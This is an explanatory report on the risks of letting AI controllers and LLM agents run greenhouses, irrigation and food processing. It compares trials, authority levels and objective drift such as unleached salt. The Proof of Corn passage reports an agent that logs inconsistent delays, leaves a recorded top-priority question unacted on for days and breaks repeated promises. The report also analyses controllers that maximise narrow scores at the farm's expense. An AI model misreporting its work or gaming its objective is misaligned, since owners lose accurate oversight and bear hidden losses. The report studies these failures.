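# Risks of letting AI agents control farms, irrigation and food processing

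## How an AI system comes to control a physical process

An AI controller is a learned or language-model system whose outputs change a physical process without a person approving each one. In farming and food production, the process may be the air in a greenhouse, the water in a field or the heat in a pasteuriser. Growers and plant engineers automated much of this long ago, mostly with simple controllers that hold one measured value steady. People still chose which temperature to hold, when to irrigate and how much fertiliser to give. Researchers are now handing those choices to control policies trained in simulation and to large language model (LLM) agents. An LLM agent is an LLM that runs in a loop with tools, memory and a goal, repeatedly observing, deciding and acting.

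Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitor and move physical equipment, as distinct from office computing. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes factory control, building automation and transport systems in its definition.

### The control loop

The basic unit of OT is the control loop. NIST's glossary entry *Control Loop* lists its parts as sensors, a controller, actuators such as valves and motors, and the signals that pass between them. In a tomato greenhouse on a cold night, the loop might run as follows.

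1. A sensor measures the air at 17.4 °C.
2. The controller compares this reading with the setpoint, the value that the loop tries to hold, here 19 °C.
3. From the gap of 1.6 degrees the controller computes a command, say to open the heating valve from 20 to 35 per cent.
4. The actuator, a motor on the valve, carries out the command.
5. The process responds. Hot water warms the air over the next few minutes, while wind and cold glass pull the other way. Engineers call such outside influences disturbances.
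6. The sensor measures again, and the cycle repeats.

This is a closed loop, because measurements of the process determine the next action on it. A timer that opens an irrigation valve at six every morning is not a closed loop, because it waters the field whether or not it rained overnight.

Rasheed, Ravik and San (2025), in *Hybrid Modeling, Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning, and Large Language Model Driven Control*, built a miniature greenhouse of 50 by 50 by 60 centimetres with a 100-watt heater and a fan. They wrote its heat balance as

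dT/dt = H / (ρ·V·Cp) − F·(T − Tout) / V

Here T is the inside temperature, Tout the outside temperature, H the heating power, F the airflow through the fan and V the volume of the box; ρ and Cp are the density and specific heat of air. The first term represents heating and the second cooling. The equation ignores heat loss through the walls and the effect of the plant, and it predicted the measured temperatures poorly in every test. A closed loop can correct much of this kind of error because it soon measures the temperature again, but it cannot correct a wrong measurement or a wrong setpoint, because it has nothing to check them against.

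### The layers of a plant

In a larger plant, the setpoint usually comes from another layer of control. *Understand Advanced Process Control*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, describes field devices at the bottom, then regulatory controllers that each keep one pressure, temperature or flow within limits. Above these, advanced process control manages a set of variables together for a whole unit, and production control coordinates the units. According to lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, the regulatory layer stops sensitive values from drifting, and the supervisory layer controls the variables that determine the economics. Company planning is the top layer, where decisions are made weekly, monthly or quarterly, according to Safari Books Online's *The Control and Optimization Hierarchy*.

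A greenhouse has the same structure on a smaller scale. A fast loop in a simple dedicated controller moves the heating valve. Supervisory control chooses the night temperature, the humidity limit, the CO2 level and the hours of lamp light. Planning sets the crop and the planting date. *RL-Guided MPC for Autonomous Greenhouse Control* (2025) points out that the most profitable operation keeps changing the setpoints for temperature, humidity and CO2 instead of holding them fixed. Doing this well takes experience, and *Improving greenhouse fruit-production control by integrating reinforcement learning* (van Laatum, Msaad and colleagues, 2026) gives the growing scarcity of experienced staff as one reason to automate it.

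An AI controller can operate at any of these layers. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a survey of language models in control systems, distinguish four roles for an LLM. An interpreter turns logs and spoken goals into an estimate the controller can use; a supervisor chooses setpoints, limits and controller gains; a planner breaks a task into steps; and an in-loop policy issues the actuator commands itself. Engineers can prove less about the whole system the closer the model is to the fast loop. The fastest loops need a reply within milliseconds, but an LLM takes seconds or more and can give different answers to the same prompt. Du and Chan therefore favour using the LLM as a slow supervisor, with a conventional controller running the process between calls. If a call fails, the controller keeps the last setpoint.

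Du and Chan also sketch what a proof of safety would look like for that arrangement. The setpoint in force is θ = θ* + δ, where θ* is the ideal value and δ is the model's error. This error disturbs the actuator command by at most L·|δ|, where L measures how strongly the fast controller reacts to a change of setpoint. If the inner loop is stable against disturbances of that size, a limited error by the LLM makes the process deviate only by a limited amount. They call this a design template, not a theorem. Even where it holds, it guarantees only that the air will settle near the chosen setpoint, and the process can be stable at a night temperature two degrees too low for the fruit to set.

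Official guidance on using LLMs is more cautious. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cyber-security agencies, use the Purdue model, a standard scheme that numbers plant layers from 0 (field devices) to 5 (business networks). They place predictive machine learning at levels 0 to 3 and LLMs typically at levels 4 and 5, and write that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT). Several of the experimental systems described later in this report use an LLM below level 4.

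### Three kinds of AI controller

The first kind optimises over a model of the process, which may come from physics, from data or from both. Its usual form is model predictive control (MPC). At each step the controller takes the measured state and a weather forecast, searches for the sequence of commands that scores best over a fixed horizon, applies only the first command, and then starts again from the new measurement. In the simulated tomato greenhouse of van Laatum and colleagues the score for each step is

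fruit growth × price − cost of heat, CO2 and electricity − penalties for leaving the climate limits

The penalties are needed partly because the greenhouse model does not include the effect of poor air quality on crop disease. Without them, the optimiser could keep the greenhouse damp without lowering its score. The designers choose the weight of each penalty, and these weights strongly affect what the controller does.

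The greenhouse model has 27 state variables and takes so long to solve that the optimiser is limited to planning one hour ahead. Fruit takes 40 to 60 days to develop, so the optimiser counts the full cost of heating but very little of the harvest that the heat helps produce.

Reinforcement learning (RL) moves the computation into training, before the controller is used. A training program lets a control policy act in a simulator, rewards or penalises the outcome, and adjusts the policy to collect more reward. Van Laatum and colleagues trained their policy for four million five-minute steps, or about 38 simulated years. The finished policy is a neural network that turns readings into commands almost at once, with no search.

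The RL policy also has a limited horizon. To keep training stable, the paper discounts each later step by a factor of 0.995, which gives an effective horizon of about 200 steps, or roughly 16 hours. At that rate, a gain one day away counts for 24 per cent of its value, and a gain one week away for less than 0.01 per cent. The reward credits fruit as it grows, not only at picking, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. The paper proposes combining the two methods, with the RL policy setting the target state for the short-horizon optimiser. On 25 weather records not used in training, the combination scored 54 per cent higher than RL alone, but each test covered a single simulated day.

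An LLM agent works on text, so software around the model writes the readings into a prompt, and the model replies with an action in a format that the software can check and pass on. In the simplest version by Rasheed and colleagues, the prompt gives the target, inside and outside temperatures, and the model returns heater and fan settings with a written reason. Another version lets the LLM test several settings on a predictive model before it picks one. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) describes heater control on a small physical rig, where a separate validation agent judges whether each proposed action would bring the temperature closer to the target.

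Longer tasks need more components around the model. *Toward Self-Adaptive Physical AI* (Kaushik, Tan and Yu, 2026) divides the daily care of a simulated wheat field among four LLM roles: one summarises the state, one proposes an action, one revises the amount and one reviews the result. A fixed program then checks that the action is within limits. In *SlowLab* (Ding and Feng, 2026), the agent chooses the climate settings for entire greenhouse crops. Each call to the model includes the task, a summary of the current state, the six latest exchanges and a 2,000-character notebook that the model maintains. An observation from two months ago reaches the model only if it is still in the notebook or the summary, or if the model retrieves the old records.

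| System | Takes in | Puts out | Acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser, van Laatum and colleagues | Full state of the greenhouse model, weather for the next hour | Commands for boiler, lamps, CO2, vents and two screens | Every 5 minutes |
| RL policy, van Laatum and colleagues | Indoor climate, fruit, time, outdoor weather, last commands | Changes to the same six actuators, each at most 10% of its maximum | Every 5 minutes |
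| LLM controller, Rasheed and colleagues | Three temperatures, as a sentence | Heater power, fan on or off, a reason | At each control step |
| LLM agent, Kaushik and colleagues | 15 weather, soil and crop variables, as reports | One of 17 actions: water, one of three nutrients, or nothing | Daily for 241 days |
| LLM agent, Ding and Feng | Task, state summary, notebook, records on request | Six climate settings | Once per 180-day crop |

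Different kinds of AI system can use the same measurements. Kaushik and colleagues gave an RL policy the same 15 variables and 17 actions as their LLM agent, but the policy received the variables as a list of numbers instead of written reports.

### How soon an error shows

In crops and greenhouses, the controller handles heat, ventilation, light, CO2 and feeding. A wrong command changes the air within minutes and affects the fruit weeks later. The financial effect takes even longer to see, because in Ding and Feng's simulated greenhouses, as in most real ones, nobody knows a crop's margin until the crop has ended.

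Irrigation controllers operate pumps and valves, and often set the dose of fertiliser in the water. A flow meter shows a stuck valve at once, and soil moisture readings reveal a missed watering within hours or days. Mild stress in the crop may not show until the harvest is weighed. Without occasional heavy watering, salt can build up in the root zone and take years to reduce the yield.

Food processing has the fastest control loops. Its controllers regulate temperatures, flows, holding times and ingredient ratios, and a pasteuriser must divert underheated milk within seconds. Other errors can go unnoticed until long after production. A powder that is slightly too damp, or a seal that is slightly too weak, can pass inspection and lead to customer complaints after months in a warehouse.

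### Slow failure

In a slow failure, each day looks acceptable while the harm builds up over weeks, seasons or years. Simulations by Kaushik and colleagues include a related but extreme case. Their RL policy, trained on one site and one weather year, produced 5,976 kilograms of wheat per hectare there. In a different climate and soil, it produced only 110 kilograms per hectare, after applying 632 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare and 113 centimetres of irrigation. This kind of difference between training conditions and conditions of use is called distribution shift. All of the policy's daily actions were on the permitted list. A policy trained this narrowly is a weak example of RL control, and a farmer walking the field would have seen the trouble well before harvest, but a loss of eight per cent would have been far harder to see.

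Slow failures arise in two ways. One is objective drift, a growing gap between what the controller in effect pursues and what its owner wants. Suppose an orchard owner wants trees that bear for twenty years and sets the controller to maximise fruit per cubic metre of water. For the first few years, wet winters wash the salt out of the soil, and maximising the score also keeps the trees healthy. Three dry winters follow, and salt builds up. Flushing it out would use extra water and add no fruit that season, so the controller never does it, and the roots decline while its score stays high.

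The other route is a misread condition, in which the controller acts on wrong information about the process because of a faulty sensor, an outdated model or a mistaken interpretation. In a milk-powder dryer, for example, a coating might slowly build up on the humidity sensor, making it read lower every week. The controller then treats the powder as drier than it is and turns down the heat to save gas. Each lot comes out slightly damper than the last but still within the limit, and four months later some of them cake in storage. An investigator has to know which route a failure took before changing anything, because the remedy for the dryer is an accurate sensor, which would not have saved the orchard from a bad objective.

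Sudden failures are easier to notice than gradual ones. If a heating valve sticks shut on a January night, the greenhouse loses eight degrees in an hour, an alarm trips, and the staff first check whatever changed that evening. A drift of 0.03 degrees a day adds up to three degrees in a hundred days, but no day looks different from the one before. If the sensor is drifting, the control loop holds the false reading at the setpoint while the actual temperature moves away from it, so a fixed alarm limit doesn't trip either. Staff can also attribute a poor result to the weather, the seed or the market.

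More data does not always help. Ding and Feng compared three language models and a conventional optimiser on 48 simulated sites, with and without access to readings from the growing crops. Access to the readings did not improve the final climate settings chosen by any of the four. The language models planted in two batches, so readings taken during the season could not change what they planted. A planted crop also leaves little room for correction. In the simulation, the systems could only let it keep growing under its original settings or destroy it.

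## Deciding which decisions to hand over

A planted crop leaves little room for correction, so its owner has to choose before the season starts which decisions the controller may make and which stay with people. There is little experience with real crops and equipment to guide that choice. A few greenhouse trials have compared AI controllers with skilled growers over an entire crop. The remaining experience comes from a single tomato plant, a plot of sweet corn, a laboratory box and a few industrial installations described mainly by their suppliers.

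### Cucumbers under three controllers

Wageningen University & Research ran one of the trials against growers at its greenhouse research station in Bleiswijk, the Netherlands. *AGROS*, the project's 2025 final report by Dieleman, Petropoulou and colleagues, describes three identical compartments of 96 square metres. The team planted all three with the same cucumber variety on 11 January 2023 and picked the last fruit on 11 May.

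A member of the greenhouse staff ran the first compartment on the advice of cultivation experts. A digital twin, a simulation of the greenhouse and crop that the team kept up to date with real measurements, ran the second. Every day the software tested strategies on the simulation and applied the one with the best predicted balance of costs and fruit. An RL policy, trained on millions of simulated attempts, ran the climate in the third.

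The growers, the digital twin and the RL policy all worked towards the same objective, the value of the cucumbers minus the cost of heat, electricity and CO2, but they had different authority. The growers made all eight kinds of decision listed in the final report. The digital twin made six: heating, lighting, CO2, screens, irrigation and how many young fruits to remove. The RL policy made only the first four, and it started after copying the growers' settings for three weeks, until the first fruits had set. In every compartment, people planted, trained and picked the crop, and the expert group adjusted the nutrients. The comparison did not cover pest control.

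The team also measured the plants by hand, so that a broken sensor could not disrupt crop management, and a person entered the share of irrigation water that drained away into the software. The RL policy received data on the weather and the indoor climate but none on the crop, so if disease had slowed the plants, it would have gone on heating and lighting them as before.

| | Growers | RL policy | Digital twin |
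|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of decision made | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Fruit per mole of light | 24.5 g | 22.2 g | 20.1 g |
| Spending on heat, power and CO2 | Highest | Between the two | Lowest |
| Profit | Highest | Second | Lowest |

The growers spent the most but also made the most profit, because their plants turned light into fruit more efficiently. Their compartment yielded 119.5 cucumbers per square metre, 27 per cent more than the planned 94, although the report's summary describes the harvest as a close match to the plan.

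The digital twin's spending was low largely because it assumed that light would produce less fruit than the growers expected. *Autonomous greenhouse climate and crop control in high wire cucumber*, a presentation on the same trial by Dieleman, Elings and colleagues, sets out the calculation. The lamps needed 0.11 kilowatt-hours to produce one mole of light, the unit growers use to measure it. That cost 3.3 cents at night rates and 4.4 cents at peak rates. Cucumbers were worth €1.73 a kilogram. The twin assumed that a mole of light would produce 21 grams of fruit, worth 3.6 cents. Lighting at peak rates would therefore lose money, so the twin ran the lamps at half power in those hours. The growers assumed 25 grams, worth 4.3 cents, which almost covered the peak price, and they left the lamps on.

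The twin's compartment then produced about 20 grams per mole. This seemed to confirm the assumption, so the team did not revise it. The growers, however, got 24.5 grams per mole from the same variety in an identical compartment. Dieleman and colleagues suspect that larger day-to-day temperature swings under both automatic controllers lowered their efficiency, but say the cause is hard to establish. Without the growers' result for comparison, the twin's season would have looked like a success, because it kept costs down, it made a profit on paper, and its central assumption matched the data.

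Each controller in this trial had only one compartment, so differences between compartments, or in how the teams pruned, could explain part of the result. *AGROS validation trial confirms the feasibility of autonomous control in greenhouses*, a news item from Wageningen University & Research, calls the trial one of the first in which RL controlled a greenhouse fully autonomously, though "fully" covers only four of the eight kinds of decision. The presentation concludes that autonomous control of a cucumber greenhouse is ready for use. The final report is more cautious about RL, saying that it needs feedback from the crop and control over ventilation, irrigation and crop management before it is commercially viable.

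### A tomato plant and a plot of corn

The best-known case of an LLM agent growing food involves one tomato plant in Boise, Idaho. HortiDaily's *Experiment tests using AI to grow tomatoes without human involvement* reports that the developer Martin DeVido connected Anthropic's Claude model to the sensors and equipment of a small greenhouse. Every 15 to 30 minutes, Claude read the temperature, humidity, soil condition and CO2, then adjusted the lamps, ventilation, irrigation, humidifiers and heaters. When a hardware fault cut off the light, heat and airflow, Claude detected the failure and restored them before the plant suffered. HortiDaily took this account from two other news sites.

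In *CLAUDE + SOL*, the developer @d33v33d0 writes that the plant depended on Claude for 100 days with "No human backup", and that it fruited. *CLAUDE + SOL* also explains how the agent could run for so long. At the end of each cycle, Claude called a "sleep" tool, chose when to wake up, and wrote a short summary of what it had observed and done. The software then deleted everything else from that cycle, so the model depended on its own notes, much as in Ding and Feng's simulations.

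The experiment shows that an LLM can operate real greenhouse equipment for months, which was not obvious beforehand, but it is weak evidence of how well an LLM does the job. It involved only one plant, with no comparison plant run by a timer and a thermostat, which might also have kept a tomato alive. DeVido had also built a web page and set up a camera to follow the plant in real time. He may never have stepped in, but he could spot trouble early in a way that a farmer with forty greenhouses could not.

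"Proof of Corn" gave an agent a season-long project and almost no equipment. The entrepreneur Seth Goldstein started it in January 2026 after the investor Fred Wilson argued that AI could write code but not affect the physical world. Goldstein's agent, Farmer Fred, ran on Anthropic's software and worked mainly by email. It had to find land, farmers and transport, and get sweet corn on sale at a New York market by 2 August.

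For *Can AI Grow Corn?*, Xu (2026) corresponded with the agent, Farmer Fred, and interviewed Goldstein. The project's website called Farmer Fred fully autonomous, but the agent told Xu that Goldstein and two colleagues, Joseph and Dan Nelson, held the real authority. Goldstein and Joseph Nelson received copies of every email. When the agent recommended a soil treatment, a prospective adviser refused to rely on a computer's advice, and Goldstein spent an hour on the phone confirming it. The agent promised three times to remove Xu's email address from the website, but traces of it remained.

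The project keeps a public log of the agent's checks, which run about every six hours. Dan Nelson, who works the family farm in Iowa, finished planting on 22 May and asked about the monitoring equipment. From 4 to 15 June, the agent repeatedly ranked his question as the most urgent matter, but none of those checks led to an action. It marked most of these decisions as needing no approval, so it was not waiting for permission. It recorded the delay as 16 days on 7 June and as three days on 8 June. On 14 June it recorded the planting as complete, and ten seconds later it posted on social media that the field was about to become a corn field.

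Each entry, read alone, had a sensible priority and a clear reason. The problem was visible only in a week of entries read together, or in the field. Xu finished the profile in spring 2026, months before the planned sale, so it doesn't show whether the corn reached the market. The only work the agent is known to have done was writing emails and keeping a log, while Nelson planted the seed.

### A laboratory box and a distillation column

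Rasheed and colleagues built a miniature greenhouse in which an MPC controller, RL policies and several versions of an LLM controller all controlled the same heater and fan, allowing a comparison that the larger cases do not. Each controller had to follow a changing target temperature. The researchers trained the RL policy for 100,000 steps on a predictive model and then moved it to the physical greenhouse, where a further day's worth of training did not improve it. The LLM was GPT-4o, with no training for the task.

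MPC had the lowest average error, RL's was somewhat higher, and the error of the LLM versions varied widely with their prompts and tools. But the temperature sensor was only accurate to within half a degree, and Rasheed and colleagues decline to rank the three on that evidence.

How the controllers reached the target is more informative than their ranking. When the score counted only temperature error, the RL policy left the fan on almost all the time, so the heater had to run continuously against it. This kept the temperature curve smooth but wasted energy. Once the researchers added a penalty for using the equipment, the policy ran the fan only for cooling but followed the target less closely. The best LLM version behaved much like MPC and used the heater and fan more, but when prompted to use them less, it did so with no significant loss of accuracy. The test covered only temperature control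 in a box half a metre wide. The box contained a plant as a source of disturbance, but the researchers did not test its growth.

Industrial plants have more at stake, and most of the public evidence about them comes from vendors. Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, announced in 2022 that an RL controller had run a distillation column at a chemical plant of the JSR group for 35 days. In 2023 it announced that ENEOS Materials, which had taken over the plant, was adopting the controller for regular use. A second year of operation is better evidence than a demonstration, because a plant manager would be unlikely to keep a controller that often caused trouble. Still, these claims come from a vendor and its customer rather than an independent trial. For irrigation networks and food factories, suppliers' claims of savings are common, but side-by-side comparisons like the one in Bleiswijk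 are hard to find.

### What a good season proves

If a controller fails badly in a fraction p of seasons, the chance of n good seasons in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A controller that ruins 19 crops out of 20 therefore still has a 5 per cent chance of looking fine after one season. Ruling out a failure rate of one in ten with the usual 95 per cent confidence takes 29 good seasons in a row. Twenty-nine compartments in the same winter would not provide the same evidence, because they share the weather, the software and the prices.

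The published cases probably also overrepresent successes. A developer whose crop fails has little reason to write it up, and a supplier has even less. AGROS is more trustworthy in this respect because Dieleman and colleagues reported that their own controllers did worse than the growers.

The cucumber trial lasted 120 days and the tomato experiment about 100. Both were too short to show salt building up over three dry years or an orchard slowly declining.

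### Four levels of authority

"Autonomous" has meant something different in each of these cases, so it is more useful to ask what has to happen for each decision after the controller produces an output and before a valve moves. There are four common arrangements.

1. Advise. The system makes a recommendation and a person carries it out, or doesn't. It has no connection through which it could act.
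2. Act after approval. The system prepares the command, and nothing moves until a person confirms it.
3. Act within limits. The system acts by itself inside a range that people have set and that separate software or hardware enforces. Outside the range it has to ask, or a simpler controller takes over.
4. Act freely. The system can issue any command that the equipment will accept.

Only systems at the last two levels count as AI controllers here, because at the first two a person approves every action. The system running the tomato plant was close to the fourth level. The RL policy at Bleiswijk made four kinds of decision alone and had no access to the rest, which puts it at the third level. Farmer Fred had a good deal of freedom in managing its inbox but none in managing the field.

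Requiring a person to approve each decision works only when they have time to look at the reasons, as with decisions that come up weekly or once a season. A controller that acts every five minutes would produce 288 requests a day, and within a week the person on duty would be approving them without reading them. For decisions this frequent, the realistic options are to have the agent advise on general strategy or to let it act within limits.

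An agent's authority is best set separately for each decision. The same agent can adjust the night temperature within limits, ask for approval before changing the feeding recipe, and only advise on the planting date. A grower can also give the agent more authority as evidence accumulates. In a simple form of this, the RL policy copied the growers for the three weeks before fruit set, when the young crop is most sensitive.

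### Three questions for each decision

The right level for each decision depends mainly on how soon a wrong command would cause harm, whether anyone could undo it, and whether the equipment has a safe state. A safe state is one that people can put the equipment into and leave it in without harm.

A person can be the safeguard only if the time to harm is longer than the time needed to notice the problem, get to the site and fix it. If an alarm takes 10 minutes to reach someone who lives 40 minutes away, and the repair takes another half an hour, the process must survive 80 minutes unattended. A wheat field can easily do that, but a closed poultry house on a hot afternoon may not.

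Whether harm can be undone depends on both the crop and the command. A greenhouse that was too cool last night can be warmer tonight, and the cucumbers at Bleiswijk coped with larger temperature swings than growers would normally allow. But the swings may have reduced their yield, in which case even that decision was only partly reversible. Pruned fruit does not grow back, and growers cannot retrieve nitrate once it reaches groundwater.

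People most often rush the question of what the safe state is, because they assume it means switching the equipment off. A fertiliser pump can safely stay off for several days, but switching off a ventilation fan is dangerous. Some decisions have no safe state, because carrying on as before also uses up water or money.

| Decision | How soon harm follows | Can it be undone? | Safe state | Authority for the AI |
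|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasteuriser diversion valve | Seconds | No, once people have drunk the milk | Yes: send the milk back for reheating | None over the valve; may adjust the heating upstream, above the legal minimum |
| Livestock ventilation | Minutes to hours | No, if animals die | Only in part: emergency openings and full fans, never off | Act within limits that guarantee a minimum airflow |
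| Daily irrigation | Hours in rockwool, days in soil | Mostly, with the next watering | Yes: return to a fixed schedule | Act within daily and seasonal limits |
| Fertiliser dose | Days to weeks | In part: salt can be flushed out, leached nitrate cannot | Yes: plain water for a few days | Act within limits; approval for a new recipe |
| Water allocation over several years | Years | Hardly: wells refill slowly and trees die | None | Advise |

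AI control is least useful for the pasteuriser valve and the multi-year water allocation, which are at opposite ends of the time scale. The valve needs an answer within seconds, every time, and a thermometer with a fixed threshold already provides it, so a learned controller could only add new ways to fail. People have weeks to discuss how to divide water between an orchard and annual crops, so waiting for human approval does little harm, and the effects of a mistake may outlast the person who made it. Most of the benefit of AI control comes from the many daily decisions between these extremes, which are too frequent for people to make well and whose mistakes can be corrected the next day.

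Livestock ventilation is the hardest of the five. A controller that balances heat, humidity, gas and energy over a whole house may do better than a thermostat on almost every day of the year, but on the remaining days the animals can die before anyone arrives. Letting an AI system run the fans is defensible only if a separate device opens the house when the system fails. Later sections cover these devices and the losses that have followed when they were missing.

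Two complications apply to the whole table. The first is that small daily amounts accumulate, so irrigation that is easy to correct after a day is hard to correct after a season. In Kaushik and colleagues' simulation, permitted daily doses alone over-fertilised the wheat. A daily limit therefore needs a seasonal limit as well. If a field normally takes 450 millimetres of water and no day should exceed 8, a controller with only the daily limit could apply 960 millimetres in 120 days without breaking a rule. A seasonal limit of, say, 500 millimetres would stop it with enough of the season left to find out why it was applying so much.

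Harm can also go unnoticed because the measure people watch doesn't show it. In autumn 2023, Dieleman and colleagues grew two varieties of chrysanthemum with 25 per cent less water than usual. Stem length and total weight did not differ significantly, and they concluded that growers could irrigate less without harming the crop. In one variety, however, only 54 per cent of the stems reached the weight for the top grade, compared with 67 per cent under normal watering, which is a real loss for a grower paid by grade. A controller judged on average weight would have appeared to save 25 per cent of the water without harming the crop.

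### What official guidance asks for

The sorting can be checked against CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which nine agencies from seven countries published together on 3 December 2025. It advises keeping LLMs out of safety decisions because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently, and LLMs in particular can produce plausible but false statements.

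In this document, safety means functional safety, the prevention of physical harm to people and property. That definition plainly covers the pasteuriser valve, but it does not clearly cover a night temperature that reduces the grower's yield by three per cent. A grower can follow the guidance exactly and still hand an LLM every decision that causes slow losses, because the strongest warning does not cover them. The agencies do list model drift as a risk, with lost productivity among its effects.

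The guidance is less absolute about control in general. It advises owners to limit active control of equipment by AI without a human in the loop, because of safety and delays in the AI's response. It distinguishes passive systems, whose recommendations can go through the ordinary procedure for approving changes, from active ones, which influence the process directly. The agencies warn that with active systems, a problem can escalate before the operators know of it. They recommend safety thresholds, a second source of measurement, and defined points at which a person has to step in. This arrangement is close to the third level of authority.

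Several of its other recommendations bear on the decision to hand over control:

- Before choosing AI, owners should ask whether an established technology would do the job.
- Every process that AI runs needs a way back to conventional automation or manual operation, with thresholds that trigger the return.
- Buyers should have the vendor specify when AI features can be switched off, and keep that control themselves.
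- Data should flow out of the plant network to the AI system without giving it standing access to the network.

The last arrangement keeps the AI system in an advisory role. If the network has no path from the system back to the valves, neither a software update nor an intruder can quietly turn a recommendation into a command.

The guidance offers general principles but no procedure for a dairy that wants to put an RL policy in charge of a dryer. It is voluntary and addresses owners of critical infrastructure. Its worked example is a fictional system that predicts when a generator will need maintenance but issues no commands. The guidance also notes that international technical standards for AI are aimed mostly at office computing, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that apply to critical equipment.

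### When people are the weaker controller

So far the comparison has been with competent human control, which many farms don't have. Dieleman and colleagues describe a shortage of highly qualified staff as the limiting factor for greenhouse production worldwide, which was the main reason for their project. Companies have grown, energy prices change by the hour, and few people can oversee climate, energy, contracts and crop health together.

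The growers who beat the AI controllers at Bleiswijk were very experienced with cucumbers, according to Dieleman and colleagues. An ordinary grower might have finished behind the RL policy, and a newly hired one probably would have. Even the experts made avoidable mistakes. They adjusted the climate and crop plan every 14 days, which was too seldom in the first six weeks. They also picked too rarely at the start, and stopped removing young fruits a day or two too late before the final harvest.

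Software is also better at some of the work. The digital twin recalculated every five minutes whether more CO2 would pay for itself, which no grower would do around the clock. It shifted heating from expensive days to cheap ones and achieved the lowest average electricity price. According to the presentation, handing over climate control and watering also gives growers more time for pruning, disease and other tasks that still need a person.

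A fair comparison is between the AI controller and the people who will actually be on duty, including overnight and during holidays. On that basis, refusing to automate can be the riskier choice. A greenhouse that has lost its only skilled grower, for example, is already failing slowly because it runs on old setpoints that nobody reviews.

An AI controller needs someone who can tell when the crop looks wrong and take over, but the farms that would gain most from it are the least likely to employ such a person. CISA and its partner agencies add that staff who rely on automation lose the manual skills they need when it fails. A large company can keep a few experts to watch many sites, but a small grower usually can't. The small grower's fallback has to be a conventional controller with fixed, conservative setpoints that anyone can switch on. How much authority the AI controller can safely have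 depends on whether the crop would get through two weeks on those settings, so this is worth establishing before the season.

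## Stating the objective and keeping it from drifting

Once an owner has decided what a controller may do, somebody has to write down what it should achieve. For an optimiser or an RL policy this is a formula, and for an LLM agent it is usually a page of text. Objective drift can start in three ways:

- The formula leaves out something that accumulates, such as salt in the soil or the fall of a water table. The controller follows its instructions perfectly and the farm gets worse.
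- An LLM agent loses or reinterprets its instructions as messages, notes and summaries pile up around them.
- An owner retrains the controller on data that its own earlier decisions produced, so its mistakes come back as evidence.

### Salt in a maize field

All irrigation water contains dissolved salt, and crops take up the water but leave most of the salt in the soil. Growers measure salinity by electrical conductivity, in decisiemens per metre (dS/m). Water of 1 dS/m, which is usable for most crops with some care, holds about 640 milligrams of salt per litre by the usual conversion. Applying 600 millimetres of this water in a year, or 6,000 cubic metres per hectare, adds about 3.8 tonnes of salt to each hectare.

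The remedy is leaching, which means applying more water than the crop needs so that the surplus carries salt below the roots. Irrigation and Drainage Paper 29, from the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture organisation, sets out how to calculate the share of the water that has to drain through:

LR = ECw / (5·ECe − ECw)

LR is the leaching requirement, ECw is the salinity of the irrigation water, and ECe is the soil salinity that the crop tolerates, measured in a laboratory on an extract from saturated soil. Maize gives its full yield up to an ECe of 1.7 dS/m, so with water of 1 dS/m, LR is 1 / (5 × 1.7 − 1), or 13.3 per cent. To supply 600 millimetres to the crop and still drain that share, the grower has to apply 600 / (1 − 0.133), or about 692 millimetres, of which 92 is leaching water.

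Above the threshold of 1.7 dS/m, maize yield falls linearly as salinity rises. The FAO puts the theoretical point of zero yield at 10 dS/m, so each further dS/m reduces yield by 100 / (10 − 1.7), or about 12 per cent of the full crop.

Suppose a controller's score for each season is the value of the grain minus the cost of the water. A full crop is worth €2,000 per hectare and water costs €0.10 per cubic metre, so the leaching water costs €92. The root zone is 1.2 metres deep and holds 600 millimetres of water when saturated, so a year's irrigation raises ECe by about 1 dS/m if no salt leaves. The soil starts at 0.7 dS/m, and for simplicity the crop responds to the salinity at planting.

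| Season without leaching | ECe at planting | Yield loss | Lost grain | Water saved | Running balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 dS/m | 0% | €0 | €92 | +€92 |
| 2 | 1.7 dS/m | 0% | €0 | €92 | +€184 |
| 3 | 2.7 dS/m | 12% | €240 | €92 | +€36 |
| 4 | 3.7 dS/m | 24% | €480 | €92 | −€352 |
| 5 | 4.7 dS/m | 36% | €720 | €92 | −€980 |

The prices and soil are invented, and the model leaves out rain and any salt that turns solid, but the timing fits the FAO's estimate that most irrigation water takes two or more years without leaching to affect the yield. The controller has a perfect record after two seasons and is still ahead on the running total after three, when the owner can blame the weather for the one crop that is 12 per cent short.

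Skipping the leaching water in the first season was not itself a mistake. The FAO advises that leaching can wait until salinity is about to exceed what the crop tolerates, and a controller that tracked salt over several years could time it better than a fixed 13 per cent every season would. But a one-season score never gives the controller a reason to leach. Leaching works best in the cool months or after harvest, when the crop uses little water, so the water is counted against a season whose grain is already sold, while the benefit goes to the next one.

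Better irrigation control can even cause salt to build up. In a worked example from the FAO, a maize crop needs 800 millimetres of water and the river water has a salinity of 1.2 dS/m. Furrow irrigation is only 65 per cent efficient, so the farmer applies 1,230 millimetres. The crop and leaching together need about 890 millimetres if the farmer accepts a 10 per cent yield loss, so the excess water already leaches the salt, provided that it drains downwards. An AI controller that raised the efficiency to 95 per cent would apply 842 millimetres. It would report a water saving of nearly a third, but the field would begin to accumulate salt for the first time. Anyone who automates an old, wasteful system should check whether the waste serves a purpose.

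Groundwater depletion is even harder to capture in a seasonal account, because it raises pumping costs so little. Lifting 6,000 cubic metres of water per hectare one metre higher takes about 33 kilowatt-hours with a pump that is 50 per cent efficient, which costs less than €7 at €0.20 per kilowatt-hour. The water table could fall a metre a year for a decade without the electricity bill giving a cost-minimising controller much reason to pump less before the well runs dry.

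The same problem occurs in food plants, where deposits slowly build up on the plates of heat exchangers. A controller scored on one shift's output and energy use will put off cleaning them, because cleaning takes an hour out of that shift and mostly benefits later ones. One way to find such omissions is to ask what the end of one scoring period leaves behind for the next, such as salt, a lower water table, exhausted trees, worn pumps or dirty plates.

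### Charging for it or limiting it

The designer can put an accumulating quantity into the objective either by subtracting a penalty for each unit added during the season or by forbidding the controller to let the total exceed a limit.

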